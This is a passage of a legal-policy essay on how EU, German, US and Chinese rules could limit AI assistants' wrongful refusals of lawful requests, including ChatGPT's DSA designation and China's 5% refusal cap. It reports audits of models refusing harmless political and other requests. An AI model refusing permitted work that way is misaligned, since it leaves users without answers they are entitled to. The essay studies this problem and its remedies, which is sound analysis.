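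Later rulings made these cases harder to win. In 2007, Universal Music got YouTube to remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that they need only honestly believe the use is not fair, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018. Under the court's standard, a sender who is merely careless is usually not liable, and the audits described earlier found far more signs of carelessness than of lying.

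Even a successful lawsuit does very little to deter false takedown requests. In 2015, a court awarded about $25,000 to a student journalist and the company behind WordPress.com after a British campaigner used a false notice to suppress an interview. The audit by Urban and colleagues implies that Google received about 4.5 million requests in six months that named the wrong work. If one of those requests had led to a similar award, the expected penalty would have been about half a cent per faulty request.

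Lawmakers could extend this penalty to people who lie to get an AI developer to block a name or a character. This change would not have helped in the clearest known case, because Brian Hood's complaint about ChatGPT was honest.

### The ban on general monitoring

EU law forbids governments from making intermediaries monitor everything they transmit or store. The rule dates from the e-Commerce Directive and is now Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, according to the Council of the European Union's final text.

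The EU's Court of Justice has enforced a duty not to restrict too much. In 2011, it rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, partly because the filter might block lawful communications. In 2019, however, it let national courts order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, as long as Facebook did not have to assess each post independently.

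The ban limits what governments can demand but leaves companies free to filter by choice. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith. Platforms attribute 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to their own terms, so the ban probably prevents only a small share of wrongful removals. It protects users of AI assistants even less, because an assistant has to read every request to answer it.

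### Copyright filters that must spare lawful uploads

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes video-sharing sites and similar platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make "best efforts" to block works that copyright owners have identified. This pushes platforms toward filtering, but under Article 17(7) their efforts must not stop users from posting material that doesn't infringe copyright, including quotations and parodies.

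Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering rules. In its 2022 judgment, case C-401/19, the court accepted that large platforms would need automated filters and that these restrict free expression, but it upheld the rules because of their safeguards. Platforms only have to make their best efforts to block infringing uploads, but under Article 17(7) they must ensure that lawful uploads stay available. The court added that a filter violates freedom of expression if it can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material, and that platforms can't be made to block uploads they could find unlawful only by making their own independent assessment.

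In principle, this reverses the usual incentive, because a platform may have an excuse for missing a pirated film but not for blocking a parody. However, every filter makes mistakes, and the court did not say how many are acceptable.

Since August 2021, German law has required platforms to presume that some short uses are lawful: up to 15 seconds of video or audio, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic. The upload must combine the excerpt with other material, generally use less than half of the original work, and earn the user little or no money. Users can also flag a longer excerpt as lawful, for example because it is a parody.

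The upload then normally stays online while the platform considers any complaint, and the platform isn't liable in the meantime. But a trusted copyright owner can get the upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and the owner declares that the use is unlawful and does serious commercial damage.

The thresholds lower L for these uploads and also reduce R, the cost of review, because software can check whether a clip exceeds 15 seconds, while a person usually has to decide whether it is a parody. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since a 20-second quotation may be just as lawful as a 15-second one. YouTube's published Content ID totals are worldwide, so it is hard to tell how many wrongful blocks the thresholds prevented. A fair test would compare similar uploads in Germany and in a country without thresholds, before and after the law took effect.

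### Weighing users' rights under the DSA

Article 14(4) of the DSA covers many more decisions than the copyright rule. It requires every intermediary to enforce its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' freedom of expression. It applies to the intermediary's own rules as well as legal ones. But it sets no thresholds, so a user and a platform can easily disagree about whether a removal was proportionate.

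German courts had already enforced a similar idea through contract law. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook may ban some lawful speech, but must tell users about removals, give reasons and reconsider after hearing their side. Facebook's terms did not guarantee this, so the court ordered the company to restore posts it had removed as hate speech. Subscribers to an AI assistant also have a contract and might try the same argument, but a court would find it harder to order a remedy because there is no existing answer to restore.

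Article 34 also requires the largest services to assess risks at least once a year. The listed risks include harm to freedom of expression and information, and content moderation systems are among the listed causes. Article 35 requires a service to consider how its measures against these risks affect fundamental rights. Most of the other risks, which include illegal content and harm to minors, give a company reasons to restrict more. The company first decides how to balance the risks, and a regulator who disagrees has to show that the balance was unreasonable.

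Enforcement has so far done little to correct over-removal. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the usual length of a DSA investigation as 18 to 24 months, so a case opened in January 2027 might not end before mid-2028.

### American attempts to make platforms carry posts

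Florida and Texas passed more forceful laws in 2021. Florida prohibited large social networks from banning political candidates, with fines of up to $250,000 a day. Texas prohibited networks with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to explain removals.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside the appeals courts' rulings on both laws because neither court had examined the full range of services and activities the laws covered. The Court did not finally decide whether the laws were valid, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to produce a better balance of views. Texas would therefore have great difficulty applying its rule to Facebook's main feed. It might have a better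 case for direct messages, where the company selects much less.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful is still relying on a human expressive choice, which the First Amendment protects. In *Garcia*, a related case, the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If courts decide that such output is not speech, states could regulate refusals much as they regulate defective products.

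A developer still has a strong argument that its refusals are expressive, especially if it trains its model on written rules. Forcing an assistant to write a flyer also goes further than forcing a platform to leave one up, because the company's own system has to compose the words. The argument is weaker for refusals the developer didn't choose. If a model refuses to criticize the king of Cambodia and its developer never decided that it should, the developer can't easily describe those refusals as an editorial position.

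### What ChatGPT's designation covers

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, making it the first AI assistant subject to the act's strictest duties. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different for a tool integrated into social media, as Grok is.

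It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that most conversations may fall outside it. A request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 could cover such conversations, because it also applies to a service's "related systems", and the chat function could be one. The Commission also expects its investigative powers to extend to related systems.

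Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading that counts only requests that trigger a search could exclude about half of them. Refusals make the boundary even harder to draw, because a model may decline a request before it searches for anything. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could leave those refusals out of its risk assessment, even though the user had asked a question that a search engine would normally answer.

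Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's material, which would have offered OpenAI a safe harbour. This probably gives the label too much weight, because the DSA's hosting exemption protects the storage of information that users provide, regardless of the service's size category. The Munich court applied that criterion when it denied Google the exemption for AI Overviews.

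### Whether a refusal requires reasons or an appeal

The duties differ in the services they bind and the decisions they cover.

| DSA article | Services it binds | Does it cover a refusal to write an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4): proportionate enforcement | All intermediaries | Arguably, if the refusal is a restriction based on the user's prompt |
| 15: reports on content moderation | All intermediaries except most small firms | Probably not, though a filter that blocks prompts is a closer case |
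| 17: statement of reasons | Hosting services | Probably not |
| 20 and 21: internal appeal and outside review | Online platforms, except most small firms | Not in a private chat |
| 34 and 35: risk assessment and mitigation | Designated very large services | Yes for search, arguably for the rest of the chat |

The first obstacle is the definition of a hosting service, which stores information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs don't fit this definition, but argue that stored prompts and custom GPTs do. Joan Barata, a law professor, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three basic types of intermediary, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*.

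Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 fits refusals badly because it mainly covers restrictions on material the user supplied. When ChatGPT refuses a question, the user's prompt usually remains visible in the conversation, and the user didn't supply the missing answer. Article 17 also covers suspending the service "in whole or in part" because of what the user provided, so a user's best argument would be that a refusal is a partial suspension. OpenAI gives this argument some support by counting warnings as suspensions in its DSA report, but treating every refusal as one would require a very broad reading of the word.

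Articles 20 and 21, which cover appeals, apply only to platforms that spread users' material to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that publicly searchable custom GPTs meet this test but private prompts don't. On their reading, a user could appeal OpenAI's removal of a public GPT but not ChatGPT's refusal to answer a question. OpenAI would have to give reasons for an account ban if ChatGPT is a hosting service, but would have to allow an appeal only if the platform rules also apply.

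Article 14(4) is more promising for users because it covers any intermediary's restrictions "in respect of information provided by" users, which includes prompts. It didn't depend on the designation either, because ChatGPT's search function already had to follow the general rules for search engines. But Article 14 is written for restrictions that a company can list in its terms, and Barata points out that some of a chatbot's content policies exist only at the technical level, not as written rules. If a model has learned to avoid jokes about Thailand, for example, OpenAI may have no term to publish or enforce proportionately.

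For now, Article 34 is the most likely source of pressure to limit refusals. OpenAI will have to consider effects on freedom of information every year and, as Slaughter and May note, before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on the listed risks. A new model could be such a feature. The audits and researcher access described earlier could also reveal wrongful refusals, but none of these measures gives individual users an answer about their own refused requests.

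### When the new duties begin

Reports give different dates for the new duties. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives the end of November 2026, PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* gives the end of December, and the Commission's announcement gives "by January 2027".

Article 33(6) settles most of the disagreement about when the duties begin, because they apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, they begin on December 31, 2026, or in early January if the notification arrived a few days later. The end of November is wrong because it would allow only three months.

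OpenAI could still challenge the designation in court. Amazon and Zalando both challenged theirs (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*) and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025.

### China's limit on refusals

China has the most explicit limit on refusals. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a set of security requirements for public generative AI services. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. They then test the model on at least 300 from each set. It must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should not.

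GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard largely based on that document, took effect on November 1, 2025. Both are formally recommendations, but developers must register public services with the government, and the requirements in both documents guide the security assessments they submit.

The 5% limit coexists with political censorship because the questions a model should refuse and the questions it should answer have separate targets. The first set covers 17 kinds of risk, including subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. The second must cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and ethnic groups, as well as health and gender. A model can refuse every question about the Tiananmen massacre and still meet the limit, provided those questions belong to the first set.

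Under the limit, developers can't satisfy censors by simply refusing anything that mentions Chinese politics. This pushes them to supply acceptable answers on many of those subjects, which serves a government that wants its own account of history to reach users. The pattern of the Chinese models' refusals in the test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues fits this design.

The test has two other weaknesses as a measure of over-refusal. Developers write their own questions, so they can choose easy ones. The minimum sample of 300 questions is also small, so a model that refused 7% of acceptable questions would still have about a one in ten chance of refusing no more than 15 and passing.

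### Federal contracts and bills in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's examples of bias include a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as their acceptable-use policies. It did not set a maximum refusal rate.

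The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed stricter terms in March 2026. Its draft clause would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's discretionary policies. This would have restricted refusals broadly, but only for government users.

A procurement rule raises fewer free-speech problems than a general law, because a company can decline the contract. It may still influence the public version of a model if the developer doesn't want to maintain two versions. A neutrality requirement is a poor substitute for a limit on refusals, because a model that refused to write posts for either side of any political dispute would be neutral but would refuse many lawful requests.

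Prominent bills in Congress have mostly pushed toward more restriction. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products. The GUARD Act, introduced a month later, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, neither bill penalized a developer for refusing a lawful request. Both would therefore raise L without directly raising B.

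### Designs that could work for assistants

A safe harbour for developers that take reasonable care would lower L. In the earlier example of 1,000 people asking the same question, cutting L from 299 back to 99 would restore 995 harmless answers and five that someone might misuse.

Whether this worked would depend on the definition of reasonable care. If courts looked only at how many harmful answers a developer prevented, refusing more would be the safest way for a developer to show care. A better definition would use a two-sided test like China's, protecting developers only if they kept both harmful answers and wrongful refusals below set limits.

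Someone other than the developer should write the questions, because their difficulty largely determines the result. All six models in the test on restricted books would easily have met a 5% limit, but only Grok 4, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 would have met it on the 64 political prompts from 2025.

The German thresholds suggest another approach, in which the law lists requests that an assistant should presume lawful, such as those for short quotations, criticism of public officials and information from official medicine leaflets. A developer could still refuse when it had specific evidence of harm. A rule on criticism of officials would cover the gap the Oversight Board found, even if nobody discovered its cause, because a developer could test the same flyer request about every head of state.

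Clear limits can encourage people to work around them. With a 160-character limit on quotations, a user could obtain a 2,000-character song in 13 requests. A developer could count how much of a work it had quoted to each account, but someone with several accounts could avoid that. This hardly matters for lyrics, since most are easy to find elsewhere. But lawmakers should keep instructions off the list if they become dangerous only when someone assembles the parts, because a user could collect all the parts this way.

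Rights assessments are the easiest design to introduce, because the DSA will soon require one for at least part of ChatGPT. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* predicts that providers of other assistants with live web search will watch the designation closely. As with platforms, an assessment could describe over-refusal in general terms and change nothing. Assessments would be more useful if regulators asked for false positive rates by subject and an explanation of any large gap between them.

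### The risk of forcing harmful answers

The most serious objection to a limit on refusals is that it would also let through some harmful answers. Suppose a biology filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests but also 20% of harmless ones. To block only 5% of harmless requests with the same classifier, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the filter might then block only 75% of dangerous requests. Out of every 1,000 dangerous requests, 200 more would get through. That could be a reasonable trade in most subjects, but in biology one of those answers might contribute to a catastrophe.

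Lawmakers would therefore probably have to exempt the most dangerous subjects from the limit. That would leave biologists and security researchers unprotected, and they are among the people that filters block most often. One compromise would let a developer exceed the limit in those subjects only if it gave verified professionals a practical way to get answers.

A second danger is that governments could control which answers count as acceptable. China's requirements show that a government can limit refusals and still censor answers, and a US neutrality rule could favor whatever the current administration considers neutral. A narrower duty would reduce this danger. For example, it could require an assistant to treat equivalent requests about different politicians equally, without requiring any particular position. Developers could still object that this compels speech, and they would have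 a serious argument under *Moody*.

Cost is another objection, particularly for small developers. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that complying with the DSA costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. Testing refusals would cost far less, but a long list of duties could still protect the largest companies from competition. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users avoids much of this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for services that can probably afford them.

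Competition may also make a new law less necessary. Refusals of political requests fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, although no law in Europe or the United States limited them. Competition helps least with requests that every developer refuses, and a law could focus on those.

The platform evidence predicts that broad duties to respect users' rights will do little unless someone measures the errors and can act on them. It also gives some reason to prefer specific limits, such as Germany's, although there is no good data on how many wrongful blocks those limits prevented. China's 5% limit is the closest test for assistants, but developers' scores on their own questions can't show whether it works. Researchers could test it by giving harmless, nonpolitical questions to Chinese models released before and after February 2024 and comparing the change in refusals with that of models from other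 countries. If the Chinese models' refusals fell faster, the limit would be a plausible reason.
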